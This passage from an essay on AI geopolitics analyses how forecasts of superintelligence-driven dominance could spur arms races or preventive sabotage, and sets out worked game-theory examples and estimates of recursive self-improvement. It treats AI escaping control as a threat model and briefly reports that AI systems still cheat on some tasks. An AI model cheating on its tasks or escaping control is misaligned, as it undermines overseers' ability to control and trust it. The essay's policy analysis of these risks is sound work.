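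Selective publication also makes forecasters less credible on the risk of losing control, where they most need to be believed. Suppose they publish a 20% chance of losing control, and a government that had assumed 5% suspects them of campaigning and settles halfway, at 12.5%. If winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is a loss of 9, the government must be 78% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same, compared with 44% if it had believed the forecast. A leak could be worse than publication, because it might reach only one government, and in the RAND model a single believer is enough to start a race. Sarah Kreps's argument against ambiguity, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, also applies, since a rival that can't tell what the other side believes may assume the worst.

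Discretion still has some value because of what Bostrom calls a "recognition hazard", in which people manage well as long as nobody openly acknowledges what they all know. Two governments that each privately suspect AI would be decisive might keep their programmes modest. After a joint public finding, both would have to explain to their generals and legislators why they were not doing more. But each side would also learn from the finding what the other believes about losing control, and they can't solve a trust dilemma without knowing that. Bostrom also suggests that the best reason for a strict commitment to openness may itself be an information hazard, because convenient exceptions wear away the habit of truthful reporting.

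Forecasters could instead release both findings together. A government that starts with *W* at 1 and *p* at 5% would not hold back however much it trusted its rival. If a paired forecast raised *W* to 2 and *p* to 20%, the government could hold back, but only if it were at least 89% confident that its rival would too. Restraint would still be unlikely, but more likely than before, because the odds of catastrophe would have risen almost fivefold while the prize only doubled. If *p* had risen only to 8%, the paired forecast would have made the government keener to build than it was before.

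Forecasters lose little credibility by presenting both forecasts together, since they hold nothing back. But readers may not believe both equally. If the government fully accepts the doubled prize but moves its estimate of the danger only halfway to the forecast, to 12.5%, no level of confidence is enough. Dominance is easier to believe, because many states have beaten others with better weapons, while nobody has yet lost control of a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman's argument helps here because it links the two forecasts.

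An honest forecast of dominance should include the doubts about it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no state can be confident of winning, because systems that excel under controlled conditions often fail against an adversary, and a current lead offers little assurance of a future one. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, such doubt raises *σ* and so lowers the cost of catastrophe needed for a pause to hold. It would also lower *W* if officials expect the winner's new weapons to underperform.

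Forecasters could also estimate outcomes separately for a world in which states race and one in which they hold back. An overall estimate mixes the two. A 15% chance of losing control might combine a 19% chance if states race and a 3% chance if they don't, with a 75% chance that they race. The single figure understates the danger of racing and hides most of the benefit of restraint. It also depends on a forecast of what the governments themselves will do. A government that learns that experts put the chance of a race at 75% has reason to be only about 25% confident in its rival, and at that level it will build even if it accepts the 19% figure. Separate forecasts would give it a higher *p* for racing without lowering *q*.

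Fudenberg and Koh prove that when a return to racing is a credible threat, two firms can pace indefinitely exactly when pacing leaves each at least as well off as racing at every point along the way. Governments would need forecasts of both pacing and racing to make that comparison. They would also want to know what happens to a state that slows down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that briefly slows against a rival that never does gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. A forecaster would have to be very accurate to tell those apart.

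These forecasts are less credible because most of them can't be checked. Only one of the possible futures will happen, so forecasters can build a track record only on the path the world takes. A government that dislikes the answer can call the figure for restraint a guess. Forecasts on smaller questions would help, such as how often hurried and careful projects have serious incidents within a year, because both kinds of project already exist and the forecasts can be checked.

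The remaining possibility is for governments to agree, before anyone publishes a dominance forecast, to share the benefits. Sharing reduces both the gain from winning and the harm from losing, without changing *p*. Suppose the winner promises half its gain to the loser, whether or not the loser was also building. With *W* at 1, a loss of 9 from catastrophe and a 20% risk, the confidence each side needs falls from 44% to 22%. Similarly, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the loss from catastrophe at which a pause becomes stable from 1.59 to 0.81.

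The order matters because such an agreement resembles insurance. When neither state knows who would win, neither loses anything on average by promising to share. If the winner keeps control of its AI, a state that learns it has a 90% chance of winning would expect to give up 0.4 by signing, so it may refuse. Bostrom calls this kind of loss an "unveiling hazard", and gives insurance markets as an example. Forecasters could avoid it by withholding their findings until the diplomats had finished, but they would run the same risk of leaks and suspicion.

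The larger the advantage a forecast predicts, the less a promise to share it is worth, because no one could force a dominant state to share. If each side sees only a 20% chance that the winner would keep its word, the promised half is worth a tenth in expectation, and the confidence needed falls only from 44% to 40%. Governments could do better by sharing something before the race is decided, such as ownership of the largest data centres or access to their best models. But access to the models would also help the laggard catch up, which would make the race closer and more dangerous if the agreement failed.

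## Could a forecast of dominance provoke an attack instead of a race?

A dominant state could break any promise to share its gains, and its rivals know this before it becomes dominant. Instead of racing or negotiating, a rival that expects to fall hopelessly behind can make a preventive attack, using force or sabotage to stop the leader before it becomes much stronger.

### Why a weakening state might fight early

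War destroys things that both sides could have divided, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that they sometimes fail to do so because of a commitment problem. Both states may want the same settlement and still fight, because nobody can force the stronger one to keep to it later.

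Suppose two states dispute something that yields benefits every year, and each values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's. This year then accounts for 0.1 of the total value and all later years for 0.9. If one state goes to war today, it has a 0.5 chance of winning, and winning would give it all the benefits from then on. It would lose 0.2 of the total value by fighting, so war now is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30 to that state. Next year its chance of winning will fall to 0.25 and stay there.

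If the state keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer is all of this year's benefits, worth 0.1. From next year, the rival will leave the state only what it could get by fighting then, which is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, or 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 0.145, less than the state expects from fighting now, so it fights.

If war also reduces the rival's payoff by 0.2, each side gets 0.30 by fighting, while a permanent even split would give each 0.50. The rival would promise that split, but next year it could demand 95% of the benefits, and the other state, by then weaker, would do no better by fighting than by accepting.

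The same method gives these results for other forecasts and other costs of war:

| Cost of war | Chance of winning from next year | War now | Peace, at most | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.325 | peace |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.145 | war |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | war |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | peace |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | peace |

With these odds, the state fights only if the expected harm from war is below 0.4. Fear of nuclear retaliation might raise that harm to 0.45. The state would then keep the peace, even though it expects to get nothing after the first year, because fighting now would leave it worse off.

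A state facing a mild decline in power can still reach a settlement, but a forecast of dominance predicts that its chance of winning a war will fall to zero. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In his model, war destroys a fraction of the prize, and the weakening state keeps whatever peace saves. If war destroys 0.2 of the prize, fighting today is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to a state with an even chance of winning. Peace is worth up to 0.46 if that chance will fall to 0.25, so the state does not fight. If the chance will fall to zero, peace is worth only 0.28, so it fights. The two models disagree about a moderate decline, but both predict an attack when the decline is total.

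Better information does not solve this problem. Fearon writes that a preventive war happens partly because the two states agree about who is gaining power. Powell makes a similar point about 1939, when Britain became readier to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Fearon also describes wars that start because governments disagree about their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. A forecast that both governments trusted might have prevented that war.

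The forecast's date affects when an attack would come. Suppose the fall to 0.25 is two years away, war costs 0.2 and the states are splitting the benefits evenly. If the state facing the fall waits a year, it gets 0.05 and can still fight on even terms, which is worth 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 today. The total, 0.32, exceeds the 0.30 from fighting at once, so the state waits until the last year before the shift. A trusted forecast that superintelligence is imminent would bring the attack forward, and a credible delay would postpone it.

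Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have promised not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon claims that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

He also notes that a rising state can have a reason to give away some of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. In the table, a leader that shared enough to keep its rival's chance at 0.45 would make peace possible. An AI leader could do this by giving its rival chips or access to its models.

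*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Its author thinks it more likely than not that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage, and that other countries could then no longer force it to keep earlier treaties. The post proposes using AI-based lie detection to let leaders prove they mean to keep their word, and building a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own government subjugate others. A rival would still need proof that the leading country had built its AI that way.

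### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of attack will prevent both the war and the race. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each great power would warn the others that it would disable any project aimed at a strategic monopoly. It could escalate from espionage and hidden tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally to missiles. They think such attacks are easy enough that this form of deterrence already exists by default.

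They argue that a state could not protect its project by burying it. Building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees would still be a threat.

They say that states need only "collectively recognize their strategic situation". This is a demanding condition, because a state will risk retaliation only if it believes that a rival's project could be decisive or catastrophic. Suppose the state would lose 100 if the project brought dominance, sabotage would work half the time, and the state would lose 20 from retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the state puts the chance of dominance above 40%, because at 40% sabotage would prevent an expected loss of 20. A government that expects AI to be an ordinary industry will not carry out a threat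 of sabotage, and a rival that knows this will ignore the threat. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks Chinese leaders might be quite content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use.

The forecast also raises what the builder hopes to win, so a strong forecast of dominance is compatible with deterrence only if sabotage is very reliable. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the builder, and it would lose 30 in a fight over the project. If sabotage works half the time, the builder goes ahead despite the threat when it puts the chance of dominance above 60%. Deterrence then works only if the rival's estimate is above 40% and the builder's is below 60%, so a forecast that both governments trust supports deterrence only if it falls between those two figures. If sabotage worked 90% of the time, the threat would be credible above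 about 22%, and the builder would not defy it however likely it thought dominance was.

A forecast that the builder may lose control of its AI makes a rival's threat of sabotage more credible without making the AI more attractive to build. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the rival's survival is at risk whether or not the builder keeps control. Suppose both governments see a 30% chance of dominance and a 30% chance that the AI escapes, which would be equally bad for the rival. The rival then faces a 60% chance of losing 100. If sabotage halves that risk, it is worth 30 to the rival and costs 20. The builder counts only the 30% chance of dominance as a gain, and sabotage halves its value to 15, less than the 30 that a fight would cost. Without the loss-of-control forecast, sabotage would be worth only 15 to the rival, less than its cost, so the threat would not be credible.

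Each government must also know what the other believes, because a rival that privately fears dominance may attack a builder that did not know it was taking a risk.

### Can anyone see the line, or enforce it?

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher who had already criticised the proposal with two colleagues, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Part of the difficulty, according to the LessWrong post, is that satellite images can show a data centre's size but not which algorithms run inside it, and that outsiders will know even less once companies keep their best models to themselves for longer.

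Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to supply the missing information, and say that one unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They add that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. But they also want companies to guard their models much better against terrorists and small rogue states, and the same precautions would make it harder for great powers to watch each other.

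Even with perfect intelligence, a state would still have to decide when to attack. The RAND researcher sees no obvious threshold, and Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no clean technical solution. The most likely threshold in their paper is the point at which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. But automation advances gradually, and a company could keep a few people nominally in charge.

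Mueller thinks a vaguer threat might keep an opponent further away than a precise line would. He adds that American and Russian leaders have often declined to act after a rival crossed a line they had drawn.

Critics also doubt that an attack could stay small. According to the RAND essay, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. Hendrycks and colleagues would target only the few projects that might produce superintelligence, and they expect cyberattacks to make missiles unnecessary. They would also have each side explain in advance how its responses would escalate, and build large data centres far from cities. Much of this dispute is about how easily developers could move their work elsewhere. An attacker could stop a training run that depends on one enormous site by disabling that site, but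 the number of targets grows towards the RAND estimate if developers can spread the run across many sites.

Hidden sabotage has its own problems. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives a saboteur cover. But a builder that thinks a bug ruined its sabotaged run will try again, and a builder that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary bug. Mueller warns that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay anonymous, although attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less.

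### Attacking a weapon that cannot exist

In the worked example, the outcome depends on the chance of winning that a government expects to have next year. Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe, so, as the volume's editors warn, even if an AI-enabled strike that disarms a nuclear power is "a technical fantasy", fear that a rival is about to achieve it could lead to a preventive attack. Fearon argues in the same volume that AI will not undo nuclear deterrence, but a government that doesn't believe him could still attack.

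A war started because of a false belief of this kind leaves both states worse off. Suppose the state that expects to weaken would have kept its 0.5 chance of winning, and an even split would have lasted. If it fights to prevent the expected shift, each state gets 0.30 instead of 0.50.

Mueller notes that a preventive attack could also come from the leading state, since a country that had already developed AGI might attack its competitors to preserve its lead. He also says that fear leads to war only if leaders come to see force as a possible answer and deterrence then fails. Deterrence has mostly held between states over the past 80 years, and he sees no obvious reason why it should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

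He therefore advises a leading country with an insecure rival to avoid overselling what AGI could do for its armed forces. He concedes that the American government is heard much less on this subject than companies that want to attract investors. His advice conflicts with the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, which works only if governments take the prospect of dominance seriously.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) develops a framework for the pressures that lead to preventive attack. The newsletter Import AI took from the paper that AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It described a resulting dilemma for AI policy researchers, who can tell officials how much AI may change the world and risk provoking an attack, or say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives.

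### Surviving a rival's success

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy, AGI Rideout, that depends less on what rivals believe. It draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid strategic disaster however the race turns out, without trying to win it or slow it down.

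In the worked example, each half of the plan could prevent a war. If protecting the AI industry cut the attacker's chance of success today from 0.5 to 0.3, war would be worth only 0.1 to the attacker, less than the 0.145 that peace could offer. Countermeasures would instead make peace worth more. A state that expected to keep a 0.45 chance of success against its rival's new weapons would have no reason to attack before they arrived.

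Hendrycks and colleagues want the data centres of the largest AI projects to stay vulnerable, because their form of deterrence depends on it. They suggest an understanding that neither side will fortify these data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot both protect its projects as well as possible and leave them exposed to reassure a rival, but he thinks most measures that protect an AI industry do little to threaten anyone else.

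How well the rideout strategy works depends on whether AI would be decisive. If AI gives a large but temporary military advantage, countermeasures can offset it, and governments that know this have little reason to attack. If the advantage is decisive, countermeasures won't be enough, and a protected project is more likely to finish. A rival that still believes the dominance forecast would then face the same decline as before, with fewer ways to stop it short of a wider war.

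Protection also takes money and time. As Mueller points out, the more valuable a country thinks it is to reach AGI first, the more it will resent any security measure that slows its developers. Private companies may also resist making their operations less efficient to prepare for attacks they don't expect.

### When the fear of attack slows a race

A government that fears sabotage can stop its project or try to finish before anyone interferes. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance each year of discovering and wrecking a secret project. A careful project that takes three years has a 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, chance of finishing, while one that cuts corners and takes a year has a 70% chance. In this case, the threat of attack gives the government a reason to hurry, which makes losing control of the AI more likely. It also gives the government a reason to keep the project secret, which leaves the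 rival guessing and more inclined to assume the worst.

The threat favours restraint if a secret sprint has almost no chance of success. With a 95% yearly chance of discovery and sabotage, even the one-year project would finish only 5% of the time, and few governments would think it worth the expense and danger. Restraint also requires both sides to recognise the same line and expect that a state that stops there will be left alone. A government has little reason to stop if its rival can then go on to dominate.

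Spies and satellites could probably find a very large training site, but governments have not agreed on what would justify an attack, and it is doubtful that covert sabotage could delay a large country's AI programme for long. Under those conditions, a jointly trusted forecast of dominance would probably increase the danger of conflict more than it would encourage restraint. The threat of nuclear retaliation makes an open attack unlikely, so the main danger is covert sabotage that one side misreads or answers too harshly. That danger would be lower if both governments also trusted a forecast that the builder would lose control of its AI. The builder would then want to stop for its own sake, and a rival that could confirm this would have much less reason to attack.

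## Would an accurate forecast predict dominance?

A dominance forecast can speed up a race or provoke a preventive attack only if governments believe it. Forecasters whom both rivals trust would need evidence for such a forecast, and they might instead conclude that AI is unlikely to make any state dominant.

### What has to be true

Four things have to happen for the first developer of very advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage:

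- AI capabilities jump quickly.
- Rivals fail to close the gap while it still matters.
- The leader turns its better AI into better weapons or much faster economic growth.
- Its new weapons defeat nuclear retaliation.

The jump is on the list because, as Katzke and Futerman argue, rivals could keep up with slower gains.

Suppose forecasters give the jump, the lasting lead and the conversion into power a 50% chance each, and the defeat of nuclear retaliation a 20% chance. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them happen is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that dominance can be unlikely even when each step is plausible.

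The steps are probably not independent. An AI that sped up its own development would also be hard to catch and good at designing weapons. For example, rivals might fail to catch up 80% of the time after a jump but only 20% of the time without one, which averages 50% if a jump has even odds. The table accounts for similar links between the later steps by giving the chance of each step if all the earlier ones have happened.

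| Assumption | Jump | Lasting lead | Conversion | Defeat of nuclear retaliation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 2.5% |
| Each step helps the next | 50% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 12.8% |
| The jump outruns the factories | 50% | 80% | 30% | 40% | 4.8% |

The last row allows for a link in the other direction. If AI software improves within months while arms factories still take years to build, a faster jump makes it less likely that the leader can use its lead in time. The chance of all four can't exceed the 20% the forecasters gave to defeating nuclear retaliation, however strong the links are.

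Even if dominance were likely, that alone would not justify racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count it as one of four assumptions behind the case for racing. The others are that somebody can build AGI soon, that a nation's security depends on who gets the advantage, and that a rival is racing or likely to. They accept all four for the sake of argument to show that racing would still be dangerous, and later question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers.

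### AI that speeds up AI research

The main argument for a jump is that AI systems are starting to do the research that produces better AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think this could compress years of progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They cite Anthropic's own reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. By August the systems did 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. The systems still cheat on some tasks and fail at others.

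If AI systems reached expert level and took no more computing power to run than they do today, one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Chan and colleagues base this estimate on the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI can generate in a day. AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on benchmark tasks lasting up to one working day, so the company could run about 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, but even the low end far exceeds the thousands of researchers that leading companies now employ.

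More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, *A*, as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

where *E* is research labour, *λ* measures how much extra labour helps and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Progress therefore speeds up if the return to research, *r* = *λ*/*β*, is above 1, and fades if it is below 1.

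The central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values, *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, each doubling of *A* takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. If *λ* were 0.8 and *β* were 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before, and nine would take more than six years.

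Two of the three estimates have uncertainty ranges that extend below 1. They also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and name other frictions, such as training runs that last three months or more and tasks that AI can't yet do. If the computing power needed for experiments grows in step with the largest training runs, better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion, but the available data don't show whether it does.

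### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better software)

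They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI software have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and on that index the last quantity is about 6.5. The middle quantity, the proportional gain in research productivity from each extra point on the index, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about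 4% a point.

The comparison depends heavily on the return to research. If the return were 1.9, the top of the range in Chan and colleagues' paper, the required gain would fall from 15% to about 8%, and a 9% gain would be enough. The two papers count research effort differently, so this check is rough, but it shows how little room for error there is. Both papers conclude that AI has not yet crossed the threshold and that the gap is closing.

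Outsiders can't measure it much better, because AI companies don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" in usable form on how strongly better AI raises research effort. Companies would have to disclose those figures before a forecasting body could give both governments a reliable answer.

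Forecasts vary accordingly. In an August 2025 study by the evaluation organisation METR, the median expert saw a 20% chance that one measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster saw an 8% chance. In May 2026 Clark forecast a different event, putting the chance at 60% that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

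Acceleration might also be brief or narrow. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half. Progress then stalls until AI improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues also think an acceleration is more likely to come first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. That would help with cyberattacks more than with building missiles or finding submarines. It would therefore bring what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance closer without necessarily threatening the nuclear balance.

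### What a few months' lead is worth

Faster progress turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. Suppose a follower is four months behind and takes the same path as the leader. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 1.9 times as good. If progress is ten times as fast, the leader makes 40 months of progress at the old pace in those four months, and its software is more than 400 times as good. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies with only slightly different technical skill could end up with very different power. Chan and colleagues expect that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, such as in cyberspace.

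Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 Epoch AI study by Edwards and Emberson, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, as evidence that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. Anyone can download an open model, so on this measure a government without a leading AI company of its own can use systems about as capable as the best ones from four months earlier.

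This gap is different from the one between the United States and China, and it is only a rough guide to what rivals could match. Companies use their best systems internally first, so a developer that kept them private would have a longer lead than comparisons of released models show. But rivals may be able to steal a private model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

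In the example, the follower stays four months behind, so the leader has four months to use its advantage before the follower has equally good software. A cyberattack might be ready in that time, but building thousands of new interceptors would take much longer. The leader could keep its advantage only by disabling the follower's project within those four months, or by pulling further ahead with more chips or researchers. A lead of months is therefore decisive only if the leader can act on it in that time.

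### Fearon on nuclear retaliation

James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI is unlikely to defeat nuclear retaliation whoever builds it first. He uses "AGI" to cover everything from current systems to superintelligence, and his argument rests on limits he thinks apply to all of them. For example, no system could predict which attack route a general will pick by tossing a coin in private, and intelligence can't replace information that an attacker lacks.

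A disarming first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. If the target had 300 warheads and the attacker destroyed each with 95% reliability, 15 would survive on average, and one can destroy a city. If the failures were independent, the attacker would need more than 99.96% reliability against each warhead to have a 90% chance that none survived.

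An attack on the command system could disable many weapons at once, so the independence assumption is too favourable to the defender. Fearon replies that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks much more thoroughly and use printed lists of random codes. He expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to follow it with force.

Fearon thinks near-perfect missile defence, which Aschenbrenner expects from robot factories, is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the targets a defender must track. If interceptors did become reliable, a rival could smuggle in small bombs the way traffickers smuggle drugs, or launch underwater drones near the defender's ports. If sensors made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

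Economic growth would not remove the problem either. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. Since then, he argues, it has been more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even with a weaker army.

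His argument allows for smaller advantages. He thinks the first state to use AI well on the battlefield might seize territory that matters less to its opponent, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also doesn't rule out that AI will weaken some nuclear forces in their current form, but he expects the threatened states to respond, at some cost and danger.

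This reply is weakest on timing. Russia had years to develop a nuclear-powered torpedo that could evade American missile defences. If AI capabilities jumped within months, a defender might not finish its countermeasures before the leader was ready to strike. But the leader would also have to build its sensors and weapons, and Fearon stresses that physics, engineering and training delay every new military idea. The leader would also need everything to work on the first attempt, while a defender with well-hidden submarines could wait.

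### Slow spread and a longer contest

Many important technologies changed armies by spreading slowly, without any sudden breakthrough. Katzke and Futerman draw on Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021), which compares AI with electricity, to argue that AI might spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. If so, the country that invented it would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage, because others could adopt it and stay roughly level. Katzke and Futerman add that even with AGI, a state's advantage might come from using the technology throughout its economy rather than from leading its development.

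Businesses have been slow to benefit from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These figures don't show what a superintelligence would do, but they suggest that better AI does not immediately become economic or military power.

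In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) divides national competition in AI into five contests: developing AGI, adopting AI throughout the economy, using it for military power, dominating the global AI market, and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety. Following Ding, Jackson separates the sprint to build advanced AI from the marathon of using it, and expects accidents and disruption to offset part of the gains.

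Suppose the winner of the sprint gains 10 units a year from AI but loses 4 to accidents, so it keeps 6. A rival that starts two years later gains the same 10 but loses only 2, so it keeps 8. The rival's total catches up eight years after the winner started, then pulls ahead. A government that believed this forecast would have a reason to invest in managing risk even while it competed.

Jackson's argument assumes that the winner of the sprint lets its rivals keep competing. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could stop them in the first year. The comparison therefore shows what a state would lose by coming second if no state became dominant, but not that dominance is impossible.

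### If forecasters find dominance unlikely

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing the race would be much less frightening without a decisive advantage. Other nations could resist the winner together, and the loser might catch up. They don't call such a competition a race, because it has no finishing line, just as countries don't race for GDP.

The RAND model shows how much this could matter. In the earlier example, accelerating paid whatever the rival did once the winner's advantage exceeded 50. Suppose an ordinary lead gives the winner an advantage of 30, and dominance gives 200. The average advantage is then 30 plus 170 times the chance of dominance:

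| Chance of dominance | Advantage if it happens | Average advantage | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 30 | 60% |
| 2.5% | 200 | 34 | 69% |
| 12.8% | 200 | 52 | no level is enough |
| 2.5% | 1,000 | 54 | no level is enough |

With these values, a forecast of 2.5% makes mutual restraint possible, and one of 12.8% rules it out. Both forecasts come from the same four invented estimates in the earlier table and differ only in how the conditions affect each other. Two competent forecasting teams could therefore agree about every step and still give governments opposite reasons to act.

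The government in the last row regards subjugation as five times as bad as the others do, so a 2.5% chance is enough to make it race, and its rival then has a reason to follow. Defence ministries often plan for unlikely disasters, so a forecast that dominance is improbable may not reassure them.

A government that gives full weight to a small chance of subjugation should do the same for a small chance of losing control. Suppose accelerating adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that the government counts as a loss of 1,000. The expected harm from racing rises from 10 to 20, and the advantage needed to justify racing rises from 50 to 100. The average advantage of 54 would no longer be enough.

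The effect of a reassuring forecast also depends on the forecasters' reasons. If they doubt dominance because they agree with Fearon about submarines and decoys, the expected advantage from winning falls, but the risk of losing control stays the same. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, and an escaped system may have no cities that anyone could threaten in order to deter it. If forecasters doubt dominance because they expect slow progress, they should also lower their estimate of the risk of losing control, since a sudden jump in AI capability makes both dominance and loss of control more likely. In the table's second row, lowering the expected harm from 10 to 6 would lower the threshold to 30, and an average advantage of 34 would then be enough to restart the race.

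## What did past forecasts of decisive weapons and of catastrophe do?

Governments have acted on uncertain forecasts like these before, and the best-documented cases concern nuclear weapons. In 1941, 1949 and 1957, advisers warned American leaders that a rival might get a decisive weapon first or was pulling ahead in building one. From 1983, scientists in both superpowers warned that a nuclear war could ruin the climate for the attacker as well as the victim. Each government's response is fairly clear, but its reasons are harder to establish because a war, an election or a change of leader usually came at about the same time as the forecast.

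### The MAUD report and the atomic bomb

In 1940 the British government asked a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, whether uranium could be used to make a weapon. Their report (MAUD Committee, 1941) predicted that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could supply three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The members had begun with "more skepticism than belief", but they now expected the bomb to bring "decisive results in the war" and wanted work on it to have the highest priority. They thought the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no nation would risk being without such a weapon. They admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale.

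Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research, received a draft of the MAUD report in July 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the report was influential because Bush, his deputy James Conant and President Roosevelt all respected the scientists behind it. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes Conant's reaction that September to plans for a definite weapon: "we must do it first."

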